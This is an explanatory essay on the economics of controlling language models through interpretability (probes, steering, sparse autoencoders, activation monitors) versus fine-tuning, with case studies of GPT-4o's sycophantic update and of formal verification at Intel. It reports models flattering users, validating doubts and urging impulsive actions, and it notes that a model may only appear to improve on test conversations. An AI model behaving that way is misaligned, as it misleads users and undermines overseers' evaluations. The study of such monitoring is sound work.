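# Will AI labs pay the upfront cost of controlling models through interpretability?

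## Two ways to change what a model does: training it or working on its internals

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability is the study of what such a network computes internally, and includes the tools for reading those computations.

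A developer who dislikes something a model does can train it further until the behaviour changes, without examining its internals. The alternative is interpretability-based control, which uses the model's internal states, as well as its inputs and outputs, to detect, correct or shape its behaviour. This usually takes more work than training before it produces results. Whether AI developers will do that work depends on what they can already achieve through training.

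### A chatbot that flatters its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (prone to flattery and undue agreement). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good before launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Three days after completing the rollout, it began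 restoring the older version.

The longer-term remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company fine-tuned GPT-5 by taking conversations representative of real use, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. This procedure doesn't require knowing how the network produces sycophantic replies. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

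Fine-tuning can also involve training relatively few parameters. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A weight matrix W becomes W′ = W + γBA, where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. The smallest add-on, of rank 1, multiplies one column by one row and holds 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that even rank-1 add-ons matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This is because such training conveys very little information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each, at roughly one bit per attempt, provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million parameters in which to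 store them. LoRA fell behind when the training data exceeded the add-on's capacity, when the add-ons covered only the attention matrices and, in some settings, when each training step used a large batch of examples. A correction for flattery is unlikely to need that much data, and the developer can avoid the other two problems by choosing the batch size and where to place the add-ons.

### Why fine-tuning is the default, and what it leaves unknown

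A developer with a chatbot in service already has training software and conversations to learn from. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* gives simple instructions for repeating the experiments of the same name in the company's training library, using about two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning. The developer can see the results in tests it already runs. It also doesn't need a theory of the network, because if the first choice of rewards fails, the team can change the rewards and train again.

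Side effects are harder to see. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from fine-tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar case in OLMo 3, a language model whose training stages are open to study. The researchers asked the model factual questions it could answer correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often it abandoned the right one. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that shows the model pairs of replies and pushes it towards the preferred one.

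Almost nothing in the training data looked like flattery. Only 11 examples, 0.004% of the total, had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly, so a careful reader would have found no bad examples to remove. The rise in sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the replies. In the part of the data behind most of the rise, a large model had written every preferred reply and a small one every rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples barely helped.

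A better test score also doesn't prove that the cause has gone. The research that Sharkey and colleagues review suggests that existing fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to what a network already contains, so a little more training can undo a model's learned refusal of harmful requests. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two kinds of fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structure, so similar performance can come from different internal changes. The fall in OpenAI's score from 0.145 to 0.052 is consistent with a model that has lost most of its tendency to flatter, or with one that has learned to hold back in conversations like those in the test.

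### Finding flattery inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations change with every token. Much interpretability research is based on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that the activations for a more flattering reply lie further along some "flattery" direction.

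An activation probe is a small classifier trained to find such a direction. To build one for flattery, researchers collect sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, record the activations for each, and fit a formula that multiplies every activation by a learned number and adds up the results. A high total indicates flattery. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes this procedure for whole layers and for attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The learned numbers define a direction, which the paper's experiments also use to change the model's behaviour.

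Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to or editing its activations while it runs. The usual method adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at one layer. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (2, 1), and the steering vector for flattery were (1, 0). Adding −2 times the vector gives (0, 1), which removes the flattery component and leaves the other number unchanged. In a real model, the directions for different concepts overlap, so the edit usually affects other concepts too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors, derived from a model's replies while it plays a role, work about as well against sycophancy as vectors built to target it. Where that holds, a developer can steer without flattery data, which saves part of the initial work.

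Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that somebody has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to break a model's activations into many features, with only a few active at once, and to rebuild the activations from those few. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI developer Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature in the smallest corresponded to sycophantic praise. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unaltered model replied that it was an old idiom. When the researchers held the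 praise feature at five times its observed maximum, the model called the user's gift for language unparalleled. The decomposition is incomplete, however. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

A search for the right direction can also fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports one such failure. It also describes an experiment by Genadi and colleagues in which probes could detect sycophancy in several parts of a network, but steering worked only through a small set of attention heads. A developer may therefore pay for the search and end up able to detect a behaviour but not change it.

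### Four uses with different costs

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Huang, Zhang and Wong (2026) divide practical interpretability into diagnosis and intervention, and criticize earlier reviews for treating the field mainly as an observational science. A developer with a budget needs to further distinguish uses with a high fixed cost, paid once before any use, from those with a high marginal cost, added by each further use.

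Monitoring takes the least computation to run. A probe for flattery would score each reply as the model writes it and raise an alarm if the score passed a threshold. The model has already computed its activations, so the probe is the only extra computation, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains from experience with Google's models. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, attached a probe of about 350,000 parameters to a model of 501 billion. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a second language model that read the text. Training the probe first required producing and labelling more than a million passages. Monitoring doesn't change the model, and somebody must still decide what to do about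 an alarm.

To edit behaviour at run time, the developer steers every reply away from flattery. The arithmetic is simple, but finding a safe steering strength takes trial and error. The experiments in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) started with a wide range of strengths and narrowed it. They kept only settings at which no more than 10% of replies fell into neither the sycophantic nor the non-sycophantic category, because a jump in such replies meant that steering was damaging the answers. A new model version has different activations, so the developer may have to repeat the search.

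A third use is to shape training with internal signals. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, returned to the OLMo 3 case, where filtering the data had failed. They located a sycophancy direction, then repeated the preference training with a penalty, weighted by λ, added to the ordinary training loss whenever the model's preference between two replies depended on that direction. Sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, and the model kept the gains on general benchmarks. Filtering the data or penalising individual replies did no better than training more gently. The method worked on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters and needed only a small search for λ.

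That is the best evidence so far that internal access can fix this fault where work on the data cannot. It comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and OpenAI's remedy of adding a new reward against sycophancy is another alternative to using internal access. The technique also needs maintenance, because training against a probe can make the probe less accurate. The original sycophancy probe's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, though a newly fitted probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

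Diagnosis is the hardest to budget for. In its published account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI identified only changes that "may have played a part". An investigation of the model's internals would compare them before and after the update and look for features that had changed. Sharkey and colleagues describe the general procedure, which is to break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a test fails, the investigators return to an earlier step, so nobody can predict how many rounds the work will take. A finding may also apply to only one fault in one model, leaving few later uses to spread the cost over.

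A lab could therefore have good reason to install probes in all its products and still refuse to fund an open-ended search for causes. Labs may pay for some of the four uses and not others.

### What holds interpretability back in practice

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper written largely by interpretability researchers. They concede that alignment (making models behave as intended) still relies on fine-tuning and data curation. They regard surgical fixes, which change only the components responsible for a problem, as among the field's most promising products but "not yet fully practical".

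They name three groups of barriers, starting with researchers' incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a practical application, and reviewers may dismiss a working application as mere engineering. The field also lacks agreed benchmarks, which other machine-learning researchers use to measure progress.

The second problem is methods. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next token, and many do not compare their technique with ordinary alternatives. When researchers have made the comparison, prompting and fine-tuning have often performed better. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged the work not actionable enough.

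The last group is about deployment. Using interpretability tools takes specialised knowledge and software, and most of the tools require access to a model's weights and activations, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models.

Some of these barriers matter less to an AI lab than to a university, because a lab has full access to its own models and doesn't have to let academic publishing decide what it builds. The missing comparisons matter more to a lab. Orgad and colleagues observe that people who mainly want to build better models will want decisive evidence that an interpretability method beats the alternatives with minimal extra effort, and that many lines of research cannot yet provide it. The Goodfire experiment, published six months later, makes this kind of comparison for one behaviour.

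### Two older techniques that faced the same choice

Engineers have faced this kind of decision before with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit has a stated property. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. The proof covers every case within the specification, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried.

Static analysis automatically checks code for errors without running it. It can examine code that no test has run, but programmers must then separate the real errors from the false alarms.

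Proofs and code analysers offered deeper assurance than testing, but they had a high initial cost and companies already had tests in place. Testing was familiar, caught many faults, and gave results that were easy to show to a manager. An AI lab with fine-tuning and behavioural tests is in much the same position, so looking at who paid for proofs and code analysers, and under what pressure, is a reasonable guide to what labs may do.

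The two cases are alike more in their economics than in their technology. Sharkey and colleagues judge that interpretability is far from able to support proofs of nontrivial properties of large, general AI systems. They note that researchers had great difficulty completing a proof about the accuracy of a one-layer network on an artificial task. A chip designer can also state exactly what a multiplier should output for any two numbers, but flattery has no such exact definition. Blank and colleagues measure how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, which is only one form of flattery.

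## When an upfront cost pays for itself

Suppose a lab keeps finding faults like flattery in its models and has to correct each one. With fine-tuning, each correction costs c_f, including staff time and testing. With interpretability, the lab first pays a fixed cost F to build the tools and then c_i for each correction. After n corrections, the lab has spent n × c_f with fine-tuning, or F + n × c_i with interpretability.

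Fine-tuning and interpretability-based correction may not work equally well. If fine-tuning hides a fault without removing its cause, the fault can return, and the lab can lose customers or have to withdraw the model. Let b be the average loss that an interpretability-based correction prevents beyond what fine-tuning would. If one such correction in a hundred prevents a $3 million loss that fine-tuning would not have prevented, b is $30,000. If editing the model's internals does more damage than fine-tuning, b is negative.

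Each correction therefore gains the lab c_f − c_i + b. The tools have paid for themselves once these gains add up to F, which happens after

n* = F / (c_f − c_i + b)

corrections. This is the break-even point. Amortization means spreading the fixed cost over all the uses it serves, so that each of n corrections carries F/n. Beyond n* corrections, that share is smaller than the gain from each one.

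The rule only works if the denominator is positive. If it is zero, the lab gains nothing from each correction and never recovers F, however many faults it corrects. If it is negative, the lab loses more with every use. This could happen if, for example, steering takes as much staff time as fine-tuning and also makes answers worse.

### New models bring part of the cost back

Labs replace their models often, and tools built for one model may not fit the next. Suppose a share r of the tooling carries over, so that each new model costs the lab (1 − r)F. Over M models with n corrections on each, the lab spends F + (M − 1)(1 − r)F on tools and gains M × n × (c_f − c_i + b). Setting the two equal gives the number of corrections it needs per model:

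n = n* × [(1 − r) + r/M]

The break-even number of corrections is n* for a single model, and falls towards (1 − r) × n* per model over a long series. A lab that makes k corrections a month on a model that stays in service for L months spreads the upfront cost over k × L corrections. Halving each model's time in service halves that number but doesn't reduce the cost of the tools for the next model.

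Within one generation of models, r can be high. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models, mostly using the base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned for chat. When some of these autoencoders were applied to a chat version, they degraded its predictions only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the chat version itself. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) made use of this for the next generation, Gemma 3, by training autoencoders on the base models and then only fine-tuning them for the chat models.

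Much less carried over between model generations. The team kept most of its training method but trained new autoencoders for the Gemma 3 base models. The first project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes for the second, nearly five times as much, partly because it covered more models and added new kinds of tool. Know-how and code seem easier to reuse on a new model than trained autoencoders.

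### What the parts cost

Computing is a small part of the cost of a fine-tuning correction. In early July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service charged $0.40 per million training tokens for LoRA training of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the price was due to rise to $0.44 that month (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (CostBench, 2026) lists prices per million tokens starting at $0.48 at Together AI, a cloud company, for models of up to 16 billion parameters, and ranging from $3 to $25 for OpenAI's models. Training on 10 million tokens would thus cost about $4 on Tinker and up to $250 at OpenAI.

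Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must also generate the replies it learns from. Ten thousand prompts with 32 attempts each, at 500 tokens an attempt, come to 160 million tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $4.05 per million generated tokens for the company's model, Inkling, so generating the replies would cost about $650. A lab tuning its largest model would spend more. Even so, most of c_f probably goes to paying the people who design the rewards and test the result.

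The cost of training sparse autoencoders depends heavily on the size of the project. In the experiments of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor (GPU). Together AI rents out a newer and faster GPU, the B200, for $11 an hour, or $9 an hour ($216 a day) under a promotion that runs until mid-December 2026. The original Gemma Scope, by contrast, used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the figure at about 15% of the training computation of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Tools that span several layers can need even more computation. McDougall and colleagues explain that in a simple implementation it grows with the square of the number of layers, but their specialised code made it roughly proportional to the number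 of layers.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the work on a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. To train one autoencoder on one layer, the company recorded activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. This took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,300 at Together AI's promotional price. A simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same machines and cost around $120,000.

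Storing activations can cost as much as recomputing them. Together AI charges $0.16 per gibibyte a month for fast shared storage, so keeping Goodfire's 33 terabytes of activations would cost about $4,900 a month, slightly more than recording them again. But Lieberum and colleagues found that on Google's infrastructure, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. A company with its own data centres can therefore face a much lower F than one that rents.

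An autoencoder's features come without names, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured the cost of using a language model to do this. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a single request per feature cost $0.0002. A longer procedure, in which the model proposed labels, tested them on new text and revised them, cost $0.006 per feature. They projected that the longer procedure would cost $0.12 per feature with the more capable GPT-5.4. That projection is probably too low, because the same estimation method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured.

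Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features. Labelling them all would cost about $6,000 with single requests, $180,000 with the longer procedure on the small model, and at least $3.7 million on GPT-5.4. The cheapest labels are often poor. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's tests a revised label beat the single-request one for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and for about 80% with stronger models. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, recall an early attempt to label the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting when the neuron was active. (Working directly with neurons does, however, avoid the cost of an autoencoder.)

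A lab can also wait until it has a fault to investigate, then label only the features involved. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) ranked features by their estimated effect on a model's answer before labelling any. On one simple task, the top 50 features from their best ranking reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the top 75 from simpler rankings, which cut the labelling cost by a third. It took about 4,000 features picked at random from the active ones to match 100 well-chosen ones. The experiments used models of only one and two billion parameters. If the approach works on larger models, it moves most of the labelling cost out of F and into c_i, so the lab pays for labels only for the faults it investigates.

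The last large upfront cost is software for reading and changing activations while a model serves users. Large models run across several GPUs, each holding only part of the network, and the serving software discards intermediate activations as it runs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) compared two ways of reading every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. A method adapted from earlier tools ran at 0.6 tokens a second, while the paper's method, which saves the activations during the model's normal run and decodes them afterwards, ran at 20 to 25. Saving one type of activation across the 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens.

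Goodfire had to modify SGLang, an open-source program for running models quickly. SGLang merges requests from different users and splits long prompts into pieces, so the engineers had to add code to track which activations belonged to which token and to copy the activations out without delaying the model. They then built real-time steering on top of this code. A lab that has paid to read activations has therefore paid for part of what it needs to edit them, and should divide that part of F among all the uses.

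A developer who only wants to fine-tune Kimi K2 can skip all of this by using Tinker, which added the model in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Tinker also lets developers send test prompts during training to see whether the changes are working.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A lab employs five engineers for a year at a full cost of $500,000 each, and spends another $500,000 on computing, storage and labelling, so F is $3 million. A correction costs $50,000 with fine-tuning and $20,000 with the new tools. If both methods work equally well, b is zero, each correction saves $30,000, and the lab breaks even after 100 corrections.

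The table gives the number of corrections the lab needs on each model over a long series of models, for different values of b and r.

| Extra loss avoided per correction (b) | Nothing carries over (r = 0) | Half carries over (r = 0.5) | Nine-tenths carries over (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| $30,000 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| $270,000 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In the middle case, b is $30,000 and half the tooling carries over. If the lab makes three corrections a month and each model lasts a year, it makes 36 corrections per model. In the long run, it gains $2.16 million per model and spends $1.5 million of that on new tools, leaving $660,000. If models last only six months, it makes 18 corrections and gains $1.08 million per model, so it loses $420,000 after paying for the tools.

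Even in the profitable version, the lab doesn't break even until nine or ten months into the third year, not counting interest. It is $840,000 down after the first model, which carries the full $3 million cost, and still $180,000 down after the second. A manager with a one-year budget would therefore see only a loss.

Of the quantities in the formula, b can make the most difference. Even if interpretability-based corrections were free, each would save only the $50,000 that fine-tuning costs, so with b and r at zero the lab would need 60 corrections per model. A serious incident can cost far more than $50,000, so b has no comparable limit. Raising r matters most when it is already high. An increase from 0 to 0.1 lowers the number of corrections needed per model in the long run by a tenth, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 halves it. The gain also grows in proportion to the number of corrections,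 but it makes no sense for a lab to increase that number by having more faults.

b is also the hardest quantity to estimate. Fel and colleagues succeeded with OLMo 3 where filtering the data had failed, which suggests that b can be positive but doesn't show how large it is. A lab that can't estimate b may treat it as zero, which in this example doubles the number of corrections it needs.

### Monitoring depends on traffic

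A monitor does its work on every query, whether or not anything is wrong, so its savings grow with traffic and not with the number of faults. Let F_m be the cost of building an activation probe and c_p its running cost per query, which is close to zero. Let c_m be the cost of having a second language model read the same conversation, and h the extra loss per query that the probe avoids compared with that model. The probe pays for itself after

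Q* = F_m / (c_m − c_p + h)

queries. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Terra, which is cheaper than the company's flagship, at $2 per million input tokens. Reading a conversation of 1,000 tokens would therefore cost $0.002. Suppose the probe costs $400,000 to build, mostly for producing and labelling examples, and catches exactly as much as the second model. It then breaks even after 200 million queries. A service with 20 million queries a day gets there in ten days, while one with 20,000 a day needs 27 years.

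How quickly the upfront cost pays for itself also depends on what the lab would otherwise have spent on monitoring. Labs run their own models for less than the list price, and at a tenth of that price the large service needs 100 days to recover the upfront cost. If it would have sent only one conversation in a hundred to the second model, it saves a hundredth as much per query and needs 1,000 days even at list price. A lab that would not have monitored at all saves nothing on c_m, so the probe is an added expense, worth having only for the harm it prevents.

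Each new model adds to the cost here too, because the lab has to fit a new probe. But the labelled conversations are ordinary text, so the lab can reuse them by running them through the new model. Labelling is most of the cost in this example, so r should be much higher than for a sparse autoencoder.

### Why a lab may still refuse or wait

So far b has counted only the lab's losses, but users and bystanders also suffer when a model misbehaves. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed this gap between private and social returns in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) and proposed closing it with taxes and subsidies. Suppose that in the middle case each correction also spares outsiders $240,000 of harm. The lab still needs 25 corrections per model to break even, but society needs only 5. If the number of corrections falls between 5 and 25, building the tools benefits society but loses the lab money.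 Liability or regulation could make the lab pay for some of the harm to outsiders.

Waiting can also be rational. If the $3 million tools will cost half as much in a year, a lab that delays saves $1.5 million but gives up a year of gains. With 36 corrections a year, those gains are $2.16 million and the lab should build now, but with 18 they are $1.08 million and it should wait. Uncertainty strengthens the case for delay, because a lab can't get its money back if a method doesn't work. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) shows how to calculate the value of being able to delay. In its simulations, under ordinary assumptions, it was best to wait until the expected benefits were twice the cost.

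A lab that invests early may back the wrong method. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team behind these huge sets of autoencoders has given lower priority to fundamental research on them. That risk is a reason to wait, but tools get cheaper partly because somebody builds them, so the price may not fall if every lab waits. Some harms are also irreversible, which is a reason to act cautiously before all the facts are in, as Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

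Changing existing habits also costs money. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) argued that the standard keyboard layout survived because typists had learned it and offices bought machines to suit the typists. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed more generally how an early lead can grow when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), finding little good evidence that the rival layout was better. A lab can be locked in to fine-tuning even if fine-tuning isn't the worse method. It already has reward data, tests and staff trained to use them, and each correction adds to the stock. If retraining people and rewriting procedures costs $1 million, the lab has to add that to F. In the example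 with b at $30,000, this raises the break-even point for a single model from 50 corrections to 67.

Lock-in can weaken when an old system closes, because its users have to change their procedures anyway. OpenAI no longer admits new users to its fine-tuning platform, and it will keep customers' existing fine-tuned models available only until it retires their base models. CostBench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that customers will be unable to start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. However, these customers can't replace fine-tuning with interpretability on OpenAI's models, because they don't have access to activations. OpenAI faces no such deadline for its in-house fine-tuning.

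A lab may also hold back because rivals can use its discoveries for free. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow pointed out that information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so inventors capture only part of its value and invest too little. Google released both Gemma Scope suites under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A competitor can't apply these autoencoders directly to its own models, but it can copy the training methods and learn from Google's mistakes. That lowers the competitor's F and gives every lab a reason to wait for another to go first.

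Publishing interpretability tools also benefits the lab that built them. Google DeepMind hopes that outside researchers will use its tools to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and sycophancy, and Google can use whatever they publish. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989) argued that firms need to do their own research to understand and exploit what others discover. A lab with no interpretability team would therefore find it hard to use even free tools. This is a reason to keep a small team, but it doesn't justify paying for a full set of tools for every new model.

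## Chip makers and aircraft makers that paid for proof

Intel, Airbus and the builders of a driverless line on the Paris Metro all paid for formal verification while most companies relied on testing. Intel was reacting to an expensive mistake. Airbus was already spending heavily on the tests required to certify its software and wanted a cheaper way to satisfy the authorities.

### A division error that cost $475 million

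Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, divided numbers one digit at a time, as in long division. It chose each digit using a table built into the chip. Some entries were missing, so for certain pairs of numbers the chip read a zero instead of a two. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 rather than about 1.33382. Intel said in 1994 that a faulty script had left out five entries. Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), examined the circuitry and found 16 missing entries, only five of which cause wrong answers. He traced the missing entries to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table.

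Intel considered the flaw "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of criticism and mockery it offered to replace every faulty chip. Intel's *1994 Annual Report* records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs. It calls the episode a turning point, because PCs had become consumer products and many new buyers expected more than earlier computer users did.

The table was part of the silicon, so Intel could fix chips it had already sold only by replacing them, though programmers could avoid the faulty instruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* gives analysts' estimates. A Pentium cost about $30 to make, but one analyst thought each replacement could cost Intel up to $200, or $800 million in total if four million owners asked for one. Every replacement also used factory capacity that could have produced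 a chip to sell for $500 to $1,000.

### How proof replaced testing at Intel

Testing can cover only a tiny part of what a processor does. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues point out in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009). Simulation is also slow. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation a large server farm could do before manufacture therefore covered at most a few minutes of the chip's use.

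Intel's alternative was symbolic simulation, which gives the input wires variables such as a and b instead of setting each wire to 0 or 1 as an ordinary simulation does. A gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 then produces the formula "a and b". Every output wire ends up with a formula that covers all possible inputs, and a program compares these formulas with the specification. For multiplication and division the formulas grow too large, so engineers have to break the proof into smaller steps.

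Intel extended the method over several generations of processors. On the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor, verification was essentially a one-off research project to find out whether anyone could verify the floating-point circuits of an industrial design. On the Pentium 4, the product team did the work itself and kept the proof code up to date as the design changed. On the Core 2, the team verified almost all the calculating circuits in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out computations, and began to reduce testing there.

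For the Core i7, the team mainly used proof to check this cluster before manufacture. It kept some early tests but dropped the usual large campaign of random tests designed to cover every interesting case. It verified more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal operations that make up a program's instructions. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. The group was about the size of a normal testing team, or slightly larger. Rerunning the proofs took a fraction of the computing that simulation would have needed.

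Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster, and Intel fixed them before production. Tests of the whole chip design had already caught two others that the proofs had missed. Three of the five bugs got through because the specification was wrong, and the other two because the team had not yet finished the relevant proofs.

Twenty person-years would cost $10 million at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for an AI engineer. Even if all of that had been extra spending, it would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of another $475 million loss by just over two percentage points. Most of it wasn't extra, because Intel would otherwise have needed a testing team of about the same size.

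Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof had spread slowly. When a company adds proof to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. The remaining bugs are in obscure parts of the design, so a small proof effort finds nothing new and a thorough one finds only a few. Proving part of a component doesn't save much testing either, because testers still need to cover every case they can think of for the whole component, partly in the hope of hitting problems they haven't thought of. At Intel, proof therefore competed on cost only once it had replaced most of the testing. An AI lab that adds interpretability to its existing tests and fine-tuning has the same disadvantage, since it pays for interpretability on top of methods that already deal with most of the faults.

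### How far the 1994 loss caused the change

Intel engineers Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write that formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at the company "ever since" the Pentium error. Managers insisted that nothing similar should happen again, and Intel began proving properties of the floating-point unit in 1996, according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a blog post for the design-software company Cadence.

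But the loss can't fully explain Intel's later use of proof. The Core i7 launched about 14 years after the Pentium error, and Kaivola and colleagues don't mention the error in their history of the programme. They attribute the decision to cut back testing to the success of earlier proofs, and credit the reusable code and experience from those projects. The loss probably determined what Intel verified first and helped the work get funding. Proof then spread because each project made the next one cheaper.

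AMD, Intel's main competitor, also verified its chips' arithmetic. It had not suffered the loss itself, but seeing Intel lose $475 million may have been enough to persuade it. J Strother Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann's *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (1998) showed that division on AMD's rival to the Pentium followed the industry standard for rounding. David Russinoff published a similar proof in 1998 for multiplication, division and square roots on the K7, which AMD sold as the Athlon.

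Intel later found an unplanned use for its investment in proof. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let programs obtain data they should not be able to read. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes how Intel used its existing proof infrastructure to look for possible data leaks in the execution cluster and found some that were previously unknown. By then, proof of this cluster had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

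### Certification credit for aircraft software

Software for airliners normally has to meet DO-178, a standard that sets objectives for developing and verifying it, though the standard is technically optional. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes it as an acceptable way of showing compliance but not the only one. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator EASA, takes the same position and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of safety and have the agency's approval. A manufacturer that didn't use the standard would have to build its whole case for compliance from the beginning.

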